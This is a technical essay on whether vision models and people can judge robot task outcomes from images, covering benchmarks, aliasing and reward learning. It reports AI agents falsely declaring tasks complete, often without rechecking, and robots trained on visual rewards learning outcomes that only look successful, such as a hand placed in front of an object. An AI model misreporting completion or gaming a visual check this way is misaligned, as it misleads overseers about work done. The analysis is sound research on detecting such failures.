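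A strong prior can make weak evidence irrelevant. Suppose the judge doesn't know the marked cap's tight position and wants to be right as often as possible. "Loose" becomes the likelier answer only when the mark sits more than about 76 degrees behind the average for loose caps, which happens with fewer than one loose cap in 8,000. The judge should therefore ignore the camera and call practically every cap tight. Out of 1,000 caps, it gets 950 right and misses all 50 loose ones. A judge that drew the line halfway between the tight and loose averages would catch 32 of the loose caps but reject about 340 tight ones. Neither judge can reliably find the loose caps, and which is preferable depends on how bad a leak is compared with a needless second check.

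Balanced accuracy is the better measure here because plain accuracy can be misleadingly high when most attempts are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model its developers trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent on a test set in which 79.7 percent of the attempts were failures. When *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes, the model labelled all of the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

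Some of what people call context is evidence about the particular case. If the judge knows that the gripper slipped during this attempt, that fact distinguishes this bottle from the others. It counts as part of the observation, and including it may raise the ceiling on accuracy. The prior also becomes useful once the judge can combine it with a test result, such as the outcome of a tug.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

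When a judge falls short of its ceiling, missing evidence can't explain the shortfall, because the ceiling already accounts for it. The judge must have misread evidence that was there, by overlooking it or giving it the wrong weight.

Navasardyan and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to put some grapes into a box but never closed its gripper. From one camera, the grapes seem to be between the jaws, and a judge with only that view might have had no way to tell that the attempt had failed. Two other cameras show the grapes still lying on the table. The vision-language model judging the attempt had all three views and still called it a success, so it misread the images.

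More training or a better model helps only if the judge is misreading the evidence, not if the evidence is missing. The simplest way to tell is to give the same observations to other judges, including people who know what to look for. If any of them reliably beats chance on attempts it hasn't seen before, the evidence is present. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) shows that the share of successes a classifier gets right, plus the share of failures it gets right, minus 1, is never more than TV. If a judge gets 80 percent of the tight caps and 70 percent of the loose ones right, TV is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. A score of 50 percent doesn't show that the evidence is missing, because the judge may just be bad.

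Cropping the image is another useful check because a crop contains no evidence that wasn't in the original recording. When Navasardyan and colleagues had a model crop each recording to the region that decides the outcome, the balanced accuracy of their strongest detector rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the detector must have been misreading some of the full recordings. Longer reasoning looks less promising. In one model whose reasoning they could read, the wrong answers came with longer reasoning than the right ones. That doesn't show that reasoning causes mistakes, because hard cases may take longer.

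It is much harder to show that evidence is missing. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the data. They train a model to give probabilities, apply it to cases it wasn't trained on, and measure how far the results lie from fifty-fifty. To check the estimate, they shuffle the labels, which should bring it down to 0.50, and test whether it is still rising as they add training data. With answers from a telephone survey of 253,680 people, they put the ceiling for identifying diabetes at 0.752. One of their models reached 0.7518, which left almost no room for a better model to improve. A neural network with the same answers scored 0.579, and nearly all of its shortfall came from misreading them.

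Applying this method to images carries some risk. A survey has a few dozen answers per person, and four different kinds of model gave similar ceilings. In a photograph, the decisive clue might be a shadow a few pixels wide that every available model fails to detect, which would make the estimated ceiling too low.

A physical object allows a more direct experiment. With the camera and lighting fixed, the experimenter photographs a loose cap several times, tightens it, and photographs it several times again. If the two sets differ no more than repeated pictures of the same state do, that view of that bottle lacks the evidence needed to tell loose from tight. If they differ more, the view contains evidence, at least for a judge who knows the bottle. The experimenter then has to repeat the comparison over many bottles, because a difference between two pictures of one bottle may not help a judge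 who sees only one picture of an unfamiliar bottle. With the marked cap, two pictures of the same bottle would plainly show that the mark had moved 15 degrees, but a judge with one picture of an unfamiliar bottle still cannot do better than 64.2 percent.

Researchers can also look for the evidence inside a model. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) recovered the visual evidence for the correct answer from the intermediate layers of three vision-language models, although it had little effect on the output until the final layers. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) separates such cases from those in which the model's internal representation of the image lacks the evidence. Both count as misreading if the image contained the evidence. For example, a network may discard the thin shadow under a loose cap in its first few layers. No probe of the later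 layers will then find it, even though a person with a magnifying glass could still see it in the image.

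## How well do current vision models judge outcomes that depend on contact?

The vision-language models tested so far do barely better than chance at judging outcomes from recordings of contact-rich assembly, in which a robot fits, twists and pulls small parts. They do far better when an object's final position shows the failure. Most of the evidence comes from *FailBench*, the test of automatic judges by Navasardyan and colleagues. It includes clear cases of models misreading videos, but it can't establish how much evidence of the outcome the assembly videos contain.

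### What the judges see

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts by robot arms (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. For each attempt, a judge gets the instruction and a recording and has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. About three quarters of the failures are natural, meaning that a policy or a person steering the arm tried to succeed and didn't. Most of the rest are mistakes that researchers staged or produced by editing recordings of successes.

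The labels come from the original sources. In some, the robot's operator rated the attempt, and in others, an evaluator watched it on site or a simulator checked the positions of the objects. A label can therefore depend on information that the video doesn't show, which makes the collection useful for studying aliasing.

Two choices probably make the test easier than real use. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. They also left out attempts with some middle grades, such as an operator's rating of "suboptimal" or a score of 4 out of 5. These choices make the labels cleaner, but they also remove near-failures, which are the attempts most likely to look like successes.

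Most sources supply video from one to three cameras, sometimes including one on the robot's wrist. Two supply only the first and last images. Models that accept video get the whole clip, and the others get 32 evenly spaced frames. No model receives force or sound data, although four sources recorded one or the other.

### The scores

The panel has 13 detectors: six general-purpose models, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained specifically to detect robot failures. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, at 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, whose weights are public, was second at 0.75. The five models trained to detect failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Each scored below the general model it was built from, though the gap was negligible for two of them.

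The averages hide large differences between sources:

| Attempts | Cameras | Best detector | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged errors of grasp, angle or position | 1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Picking, placing and pushing on a table | 3 (first and last images only) | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| A mix of 15 manipulation skills | 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
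| Contact-rich assembly | 3 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The assembly recordings show a person operating a robot arm through tasks on a standard test board, filmed by two external cameras and one on the arm's wrist. FailBench uses 124 short segments of these recordings (64 failures and 60 successes), covering eight kinds of action such as aligning, twisting, pushing and releasing.

With so few attempts, random guessing would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95 percent of tests. If 13 models all guessed at random, the chance that at least one reached 0.60 would be roughly one in six. The best result is therefore weak evidence that any model can judge these segments better than chance.

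It is less certain that contact makes the assembly attempts hard to judge. Navasardyan and colleagues measured low scores on one assembly dataset, and they suggest this may be because the models don't know the board and because the parts are small and need precise handling. Some of the eight actions, such as lifting a part or approaching it, may also fail in ways that have little to do with hidden contact. FailBench makes the broader claim that detectors do well when an object's motion reveals the outcome and approach chance when the outcome depends on contact. But nobody labelled the attempts according to that distinction, and Navasardyan and colleagues present it as their reading of the samples they examined.

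### Hiding everything except the decisive region

The cropping experiment is the best evidence in FailBench that judges misinterpret the images. One model receives four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and draws a box around the region that should show the outcome. A second model then judges the recording, with fixed-camera images cropped to that box and moving-camera images left whole.

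With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the crop raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A crop adds no evidence, so the gain suggests that some errors came from misreading evidence that was already available.

Cropping seems to help by removing distracting surroundings rather than by magnifying what remains. When Gemma judged plain crops made from Gemini's boxes, its score rose from 0.768 to 0.787, but it rose only to 0.774 when the crops were enlarged to the size of the original frame. Blacking out everything outside the box without cropping gave 0.784.

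On the assembly segments, the same changes helped much less than one would hope:

| What the judge sees | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Full images, main test | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Full images, second run | 0.567 | 0.608 |
| Crop | 0.591 | 0.634 |
| Crop, enlarged | not reported | 0.617 |
| Surroundings blacked out | not reported | 0.652 |

For Gemini, the crop corrected 12 verdicts on these segments and made 9 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 3 that could easily be chance. The two runs with full images differ by about as much. Gemma's results are a little more encouraging, but all of them come from the same 124 segments.

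The highest score, 0.652, puts a loose limit on how much aliasing there can be. Suppose that a share $q$ of the successes and of the failures give exactly the same observations, and that the outcome is plain in all the others. A perfect judge gets half of the aliased attempts right and all of the rest, so the ceiling is

$$\text{BA}_{\max} = \frac{q}{2} + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

If a judge's true score is 0.652, $q$ is at most about 70 percent. The limit could be higher, because the measured score is subject to sampling error and is the best of several variants. The score sets no lower limit on $q$, because a poor judge could also score 0.652 on recordings that show every outcome clearly.

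Combining detectors also helped little. A majority vote of the three strongest scored 0.78 over the whole benchmark, compared with 0.76 for the best of them alone, and only 0.55 on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues had hoped for more because the detectors tend to err on different attempts. Of the attempts that at least one of two detectors misjudged, both misjudged only 28 percent on average. But two detectors that guessed by independent coin flips would both misjudge 33 percent of such attempts, so different errors don't prove that one detector detected something the other missed.

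FailBench lacks two comparisons that could show whether the videos contain too little evidence or the models misread them. It reports no human score on the same videos. If people who know the board scored 0.90 from these three views, the models would be misreading them, whereas a human score near 0.60 would suggest that the views don't show enough. FailBench also doesn't give the detectors the recorded force or sound, so it can't show whether adding a contact signal would raise their scores. The assembly results are consistent with many of the outcomes being aliased, but also with the models being bad at examining small parts. In a shot of the whole workspace, the visible difference between a fully seated peg and a partly seated one may cover only a few dozen pixels.

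### Do models presume success?

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the wrong verdicts, along with the reasoning Gemma writes before answering. They followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors, and make no statistical claim from this reading.

In these examples, Gemma often identifies the doubtful point but still marks the attempt as successful. On a failed stack, its reasoning ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." When a robot leaves a toy at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma's reasoning raises the question of whether the toy counts as inside but doesn't resolve it. Gemma counts a bolt as inserted after the robot has carried it to the hole and given it half the necessary turn. In another recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. Gemma describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl, although the bowl is empty in every later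 frame. The grapes described earlier, which two of three cameras showed still on the table, are a similar case.

Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models resolve ambiguity in favour of success. The published figures allow a rough check on this. RoboFAC-7B calls almost every attempt a failure, so its errors are nearly all of the successes in the benchmark. When another detector's errors overlap with RoboFAC's, those are mostly successes that the other detector wrongly rejected. Working backwards from the overlaps gives these estimates:

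| Detector | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 36% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | about 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | about 17% | about 32% |

Gemini tends to judge that a task succeeded, and so do the smallest models in the panel, which report success in nearly every case. Gemma appears to tend towards judging failure over the benchmark as a whole, even though most of the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected were Gemma's. Those examples are real, but they come from a search through errors, so they don't show how common such errors are. Only some models tend to presume success, and the tendency may also depend on the prompt.

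### Agents that judge their own work

The habit is much more consistent when a model judges an attempt it has just made. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave control of a simulated robot to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Neither model was in the FailBench panel. The 30 tasks include setting up dominoes, inserting a graphics card and pressing toy bricks together. An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of time or turns. A separate program then checks the objects' recorded positions, and the agent never learns the result.

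Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1 percent of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9 percent of its own. Claude Code's completion claims were false 26.0 percent of the time, and Codex's 21.8 percent.

To test whether the agents' images were enough to detect false claims of completion, Bai and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the last images each agent had received before its claim, in a fresh conversation. From these images alone, it identified 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. It also confirmed more than 95 percent of the true completions, so it wasn't simply rejecting most claims. In one episode, Codex built a row of dominoes, noted that one had fallen, and still ended the task as complete. Given only the final images, GPT-6 Astra reported that the fallen domino broke the chain.

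For most of Codex's false claims in the comparison, the same model could recognize the failure in the same images, so neither missing evidence nor a weaker model explains them. The agents may have made false claims partly because they seldom checked. Without looking at the scene again, Claude Code made 69.7 percent of its false claims and Codex made 92.1 percent.

These percentages cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues dropped six because the outcome was hard to see in a final image and the fresh judge rejected many true completions. One of the six was screwing in a light bulb, which is similar to the bottle cap. Others, such as playing a tune, depended on events that had ended before the final image. They dropped a seventh task, folding a T-shirt, because neither agent had managed it. The comparison therefore shows that agents overlook visible failures, but it provides little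 evidence of how often failures are visible. Even in the 23 tasks, the fresh judge missed 29.8 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 19.1 percent of Codex's, and some of those failures may not have shown in the final images.

Telling the agent when a single grasp or placement had failed made little difference. The share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed to have completed the task fell from 87.5 to 81.2 percent, a difference of one episode, as each condition had 60 episodes and 16 failures. An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still not complete the task, so checking each step cannot replace checking the result.

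Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar mistakes in RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks that also includes driving and flying. Agents running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes stopped because they mistook an unfinished task for a complete one. The program that scores an episode may use information the agent can't access, so some of these cases may not be misreadings.

### Mistakes that people catch

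*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as reward models for real robots. The models watched 2,831 recordings and scored the robot's progress in each from 1 (nothing achieved) to 5 (task complete). The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, differed from the correct score by an average of 0.69 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for reasoning about robots, was off by an average of 0.91.

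Lee and colleagues describe some of the errors behind these averages as simple mistakes that people easily catch. In one recording, a robot that was supposed to pull out a drawer missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 5 out of 5. The model gave only 2 to another attempt in which the robot did open the drawer. It also gave full marks to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down.

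Aliasing is an unlikely cause of errors on this benchmark because Lee and colleagues designed it to exclude cases like the bottle cap. They instructed an automatic check to reject any recording that didn't show the details that decide success. A person then watched each remaining recording and discarded it if the proposed score didn't fit. This was not an independent human score, since the person saw the proposed score and a model's justification for it before deciding. The models still made large errors on the recordings that remained.

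Most of the failures in the benchmark are also easy to spot. Lee and colleagues made many of them by pairing the video of a success with a different instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction asks for the pepper on a shelf. They made others by cutting videos of successes short. Training on such examples brought their own model, RoboReward 8B, to first place with an average error of 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the model it was built from. But on FailBench it did worse than the original model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 compared with 0.68. Training on one collection's failures evidently doesn't make a model better at recognizing failures in general.

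### Which false successes does aliasing explain?

Aliasing explains a false success only if everything the judge received fits both success and failure. This can happen when a plug stops just short of its socket, or when a gripper closes around a part without holding it. Navasardyan and colleagues count both among the natural failures typical of ordinary robot work. Whether they are aliased in a given recording depends on the cameras, as with the bottle cap.

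The apple, the closed drawer and the fallen domino are not cases of state aliasing, because the images showed that the task had failed. The remedy there is a better judge, or the same judge with a fresh start and a narrower view. The light bulb and the assembly segments will remain unclear until someone measures how well people judge the same images.

Where outcomes are aliased, the aliasing explains why the judge makes errors, but not why so many of them are false successes. If a tight cap and a loose cap give the same image, a judge can pass both or reject both. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50 either way, but only passing both produces false successes. An engineer could therefore remove many false successes by instructing the judge to reject doubtful attempts. The judge still couldn't tell the caps apart and would reject tight ones too, but a robot in training would no longer be rewarded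 for loose caps.

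## What does a robot learn when it is rewarded for how the outcome looks?

A robot rewarded for how its outcomes look learns to produce outcomes that look right. If tight and loose caps look alike, the robot puts caps on more bottles after training than before, but the reward doesn't favour tight caps over loose ones. How many caps end up tight depends on how the robot behaved before training and on which kind of cap takes less work.

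### Training from success images

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, developed the method that Huang and colleagues later used as their picture-trained baseline. It goes by the name VICE. Applied to a bottle, it works as follows:

1. A person photographs some bottles with tight caps.
2. The robot tries to close bottles with its current policy, and a camera photographs the results.
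3. A classifier (a network that sorts inputs into groups) learns to tell the person's pictures from the robot's.
4. The robot gets a high reward when the classifier scores its result as one of the person's pictures, and it adjusts its policy to get more reward.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with fresh pictures of the robot's latest results each time.

Nobody sorts the robot's results into good and bad. The classifier's training counts all of them as failures, including the occasional tight cap.

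The original version also needed the robot's action for each success example. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a follow-up, calls these actions unnatural for a user to provide and removes the requirement. It also adds questions for a person to answer during training, which would help with the cap only if the person had more information than the same picture provides.

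Step 5 is included because a robot can learn to exploit a classifier trained only once. Suppose that holding the gripper in front of the cap produces a picture with a high score. In the next round, pictures like that appear among the robot's results but not among the person's, so their score drops. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, a four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point 3 metres away ended up 2.7 to 3.9 metres from it with a classifier trained once, and about 0.6 metres from it with VICE. VICE also did better than a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, because its graded score guided the robot even when it was far from the goal.

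Success in these tasks depended on position, which the observations showed. VICE relies on the premise that any outcome that looks like success is success. That premise holds for these tasks but not for the cap.

To see where the premise enters, suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of the person's pictures and the robot's. The best score it can give to an image $o$ is

$$D(o) = \frac{p_S(o)}{p_S(o) + p_R(o)},$$

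where $p_S(o)$ is how often the image occurs among the success images and $p_R(o)$ is how often it occurs among the robot's results. Say that all closed caps, tight or loose, give the same image, and that a quarter of the robot's caps look closed. The score for that image is then $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. If only one in five of those closed-looking caps is tight, the probability of success given the image is 0.2. The classifier can't learn this because it never sees a cap that somebody has labelled as loose.

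VICE turns the classifier's score $D$ into a reward of $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which is 1.39 in this example. If the robot improves until all its caps look closed, the classifier can no longer tell the robot's pictures from the person's, so $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0. Retraining then has nothing left to correct, even if every cap leaks, because it can remove only mistakes that show in a picture.

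### What training does to look-alikes

How many of the closed-looking caps will be tight after training? The answer is simple for a common kind of training that starts from an existing policy and penalises departures from it. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for how often the initial policy produces outcome $x$, and $\pi(x)$ for how often the new one does. The training maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

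$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0 if the two policies produce the same outcomes equally often and grows as they diverge. A small $\beta$ makes the penalty weak. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so $r(x) - \beta \log[\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)]$ must be the same for every outcome. Therefore

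$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The result is well known for language models, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use it to predict what robots learn from visual rewards.

Training multiplies each outcome's frequency by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Two outcomes with the same image get the same reward and the same multiplier, so the ratio of their frequencies does not change.

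Suppose a robot leaves 5 percent of caps tight, 20 percent loose and 75 percent visibly open. The reward is 1 if the cap looks closed and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Tight and loose caps both get a multiplier of $e^{4} \approx 54.6$. For comparison, the last column shows the result if the reward depended on whether the cap was tight.

| Outcome | Before training | After, rewarded for looking closed | After, rewarded for being tight |
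|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 5% | 19.0% | 74.2% |
| Loose | 20% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| Open | 75% | 5.2% | 20.4% |

The share of tight caps has nearly quadrupled, so an engineer who tests bottles before and after would find real progress. But four out of five closed-looking caps still leak, as they did before. A weaker penalty doesn't help much, because the share of tight caps can't exceed 20 percent.

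Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), any mixture of tight and loose caps is optimal, because both earn the same reward. But many rewards subtract something for time or effort, or add up over every moment the outcome looks right, so stopping sooner earns more. Suppose the last bit of tightening lowers the reward by 0.1, so that a tight cap earns 0.9 and a loose one still earns 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share of tight caps after training is then 13.6 percent instead of 19.0. With $\beta = 0.05$ it is 3.3 percent, less than before training. Without the penalty it goes to zero, however small the difference in reward.

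The same picture-based reward will produce tight caps if the easiest way to close a bottle is to twist until the cap stops turning. But the reward doesn't measure tightness, so a robot with a different gripper might learn to leave caps loose.

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, false successes did more damage than missed ones. They trained a simulated arm to reach a point and corrupted the reward at random. The arm learned the task even when the reward missed a very large share of the successes, but its performance dropped sharply as the share of wrongly rewarded failures grew. A missed success slows learning, but the robot can still collect reward from other successes. A rewarded failure draws it back to the wrong place. Under aliasing, the robot is rewarded for the same failure every time, whereas the random errors in this experiment did not reliably reward any particular failure.

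### The door, the tower and the valve

Huang and colleagues built three tasks in which image-based training should fail for this reason. In two of them, the simulated door and stack described earlier, the robot received exact positions and angles, so errors in visual perception can't explain the results.

In the door-locking task, a simulated hand must push an open door shut and then turn a four-armed handle until the latch holds the door. The door counts as locked if the latch is within 40 degrees of its ideal position, defined as 0 degrees. The handle looks the same after every quarter turn, so a reading of 10 degrees could mean the latch is at 10, 100, 190 or 280 degrees, and only the first locks the door.

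The latch starts somewhere between 90 and 180 degrees, so shutting the door never locks it. But if the starting positions are spread evenly, eight out of nine give a handle reading that a locked door could also give. So if a robot shuts the door and leaves the handle alone, the sensor readings will usually match those of some locked door.

In stacking, an attempt succeeds if the three-block tower stands and the heavy block is at the bottom. The robot chooses where to pick up a block and where to put it down, and built-in routines carry out the movements.

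In the third task, a real robot hand with nine joints turns a four-pronged valve that stands in for a screw. The hand has to turn the valve about 180 degrees clockwise, to the point where a motor underneath imitates the resistance of a tight screw. The prongs look the same after a half turn, so the valve looks as it would after a success even if the robot does nothing.

Huang and colleagues compared VICE with an imitation method, GAIfO, which learns from observing whole demonstrations instead of finished outcomes. They also trained policies on a reward computed from the true state. All the policies received the same kind of observations, so the results differ mainly because of the reward:

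| Task | VICE (success examples) | GAIfO (demonstrations) | Reward from the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door locking | 3.2% | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Block stacking | 31.0% | 27.5% | 95.6% |
| Valve | 2% | 0% | 87% |

The simulated figures are averages over five training runs. A robot that always built a standing tower but chose the bottom block at random would succeed at stacking a third of the time. VICE's 31.0 percent for stacking, though much higher than the success rates for the other tasks, is therefore about what one would expect from a robot that has learned to build towers but nothing about weight. Huang and colleagues include a picture of one VICE attempt that ended with the heavy block on top.

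VICE succeeded in every attempt when the task was only to close the door, so the method and the simulated door evidently work when success is visible. But closing a door is also easier than closing and locking it, and this comparison alone doesn't prove that aliasing caused the failure. The last column of the table is better evidence because the task stayed the same and only the reward changed.

Huang and colleagues gave the robots trained by imitation more to learn from: 250 demonstrations of door locking, 10,000 of stacking and 100 of turning the valve. In the stacking demonstrations, a hand-coded expert always put the heavy block at the bottom. The recordings showed only where the blocks went, so a robot could copy every visible movement and still choose the wrong block.

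When Huang and colleagues added the weight of each block the expert had picked up to the recordings, the success rate rose from 27.5 to 78.0 percent. The learning method, the task and the expert's behaviour stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence in the paper that missing information caused a failure, rather than a weak learning method.

The imitation results for the valve and the door are less clear-cut. The demonstrations showed the handle or the valve turning, so they contained some evidence of how far it turned, but the imitator succeeded in only 11.2 percent of attempts at the door and none at the valve.

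### When the picture does show the failure

Training can also make visible failures more common if the reward model scores them too highly. Luo and colleagues give the most carefully measured example. A simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot pulls the upper drawer out further instead of opening the middle one.

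The reward came from Robometer, a model that watches eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability of success. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Each training run consisted of 5,040 practice attempts. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with margins of error of about 3 to 5 points:

| Source of the reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
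|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

With Robometer, the number of wrong-drawer failures per success rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Training treated the two drawers almost like the tight and loose caps in the formula. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average across all attempts was 0.32, because most achieved little. Opening either drawer scored far above that average, so training made both outcomes more common and attempts that opened nothing less common.

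A standard check of the reward model would have missed this problem. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time, which looks respectable, but it scored a success higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time.

The images show which drawer moved, so the upper and middle drawers are not aliased. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. It detected that a drawer had opened but didn't match that drawer to the one named in the instruction.

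The last row of the table confirms that the evidence was available. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, and rendered the images again. A wrong-drawer failure then looks like an attempt in which no drawer was opened, and the same Robometer gives it a low score. This repair wouldn't work for a loose cap, because the instruction names the cap, and putting the other objects back leaves its picture as misleading as before.

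The result also held on a real robot arm. With 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the policies trained on the completion record in 10.0 percent, and those trained on Robometer in 24.2 percent.

A second task resembles the case where the look-alikes differ slightly in cost. The robot had to stack a red cube that had a similar decoy beside it. It chose between the two by position, so each wrong stack replaced a right one. In one arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and right ones 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. In two other arrangements, right stacks scored higher, and training eliminated the wrong ones.

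Luo and colleagues turned the formula into a check that engineers can make before training. The engineers run the initial policy, label each outcome, and see whether a known kind of failure scores above the outcomes it competes with. The check gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It would also flag the loose caps in the example, which score 1 against an average of 0.25. Luo and colleagues suggest that a person can label a real robot's outcomes by watching videos. Video wouldn't show whether a cap is loose, so somebody would have to tip the bottles over.

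In other results from 2026, the model judging the robot sometimes misread the video and sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using only a model's judgement of the video as reward. Robots reached a 50 percent success rate on just 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 with Gemini-3-Pro. They usually failed because they found behaviour that these models scored as progress although the task wasn't getting done. With SOLE-R1, a model the team built for the purpose, robots reached 50 percent on 24 tasks.

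The errors in the reviewed recordings fell into three groups. Models missed brief events, scored objects whose state was ambiguous because the view was incomplete, and gave partial credit for objects near or aligned with the goal. Only the ambiguous views are likely to involve aliasing. A version of SOLE-R1 that learned only from successful demonstrations was much easier to exploit, because it gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal.

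In a simulated nut-assembly task, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, asked a vision-language model whether each attempt had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often announced success too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut. Their remedy leaves the model alone and rewrites its instructions. A second model proposes new wordings, and they keep the one that best classifies clips from a few demonstrations, using the score

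$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

The score puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false successes, and it improved learning on several tasks where the video shows completion. It would not suit an aliased task. If the model can't tell 2 percent of the unfinished clips from finished ones, accepting every clip that looks finished scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, while rejecting everything scores 1. The highest-scoring instructions would never report success, so the robot would have no reward to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search sometimes settled on such instructions and rarely recovered, so they repeated it from different starting points.

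### People as judges

People can be better judges than these models, but they have the same limit if they see only the picture. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains an early example. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each pair. A model learned a reward that fitted those choices, and a simulated robot trained on that reward. In one task the robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

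A single flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand around an object and a hand in front of it can look alike. OpenAI dealt with this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people estimate depth. Changing the observation instead of looking for more careful judges makes sense if the original clips didn't contain enough information to tell the two apart. OpenAI's post doesn't report how often people were wrong before or after the change, so some errors may have come from people misreading the clips.

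Lang and colleagues' analysis of software assistants, described earlier, explains such cases in general. Training on people's preferences maximises how good the attempts look to them on average ($J_{\text{obs}}$), not how good the attempts are ($J$).

For the bottle, let $b$ be the person's belief that a closed-looking cap is tight. If a tight cap is worth 1 and any other 0, every closed-looking cap gets a reward of $b$. In the earlier example, the person trusted every such cap, so $b$ was 1. A sceptic who knows that only one in five closed-looking caps is tight would set $b = 0.2$. By the same formula, the trained robot then leaves 8.5 percent of caps tight, 34.1 percent loose and 57.4 percent open. Scepticism lowers the reward for looking closed, but the robot still leaves four loose caps for every tight one.

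Scepticism can even backfire if a loose cap is worse than an open one. A loose cap might be worth −1, because people put the bottle in a bag without noticing, while an open cap is worth 0. The sceptic's estimate for a closed-looking cap is then $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$, so the robot would learn to leave bottles open.

Suspicion works better in the software example, where the assistant can hide error messages. A successful installation leaves a visible message in the log, so the assistant, unlike the robot with the cap, has an honest way to look better. In experiments with a simulated user, Lang and colleagues found that the assistant stopped hiding errors once the user was suspicious enough, at exactly the point their theory predicted.

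Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such feedback leads to a worse policy than the true objective would, that policy must show at least one of two faults, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. (The proof assumes that each state always gives the same observation, and that no policy is best by both standards.) In *deceptive inflation*, people overestimate the policy more than they would the better one, which improves how it looks. The loose caps are an example. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the policy less than they would the better one, but the policy does worse work to achieve this. A robot that held every tight cap up to the camera for a minute would be overjustifying if the drawbacks of the display outweighed its benefits.

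*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states the trade-off as an inequality. It defines the evaluation error of a policy as $\Delta = J_{\text{obs}} - J$. A worse policy can look at least as good as a better one only if

$$\Delta_{\text{worse}} - \Delta_{\text{better}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{better}} - J_{\text{worse}}.$$

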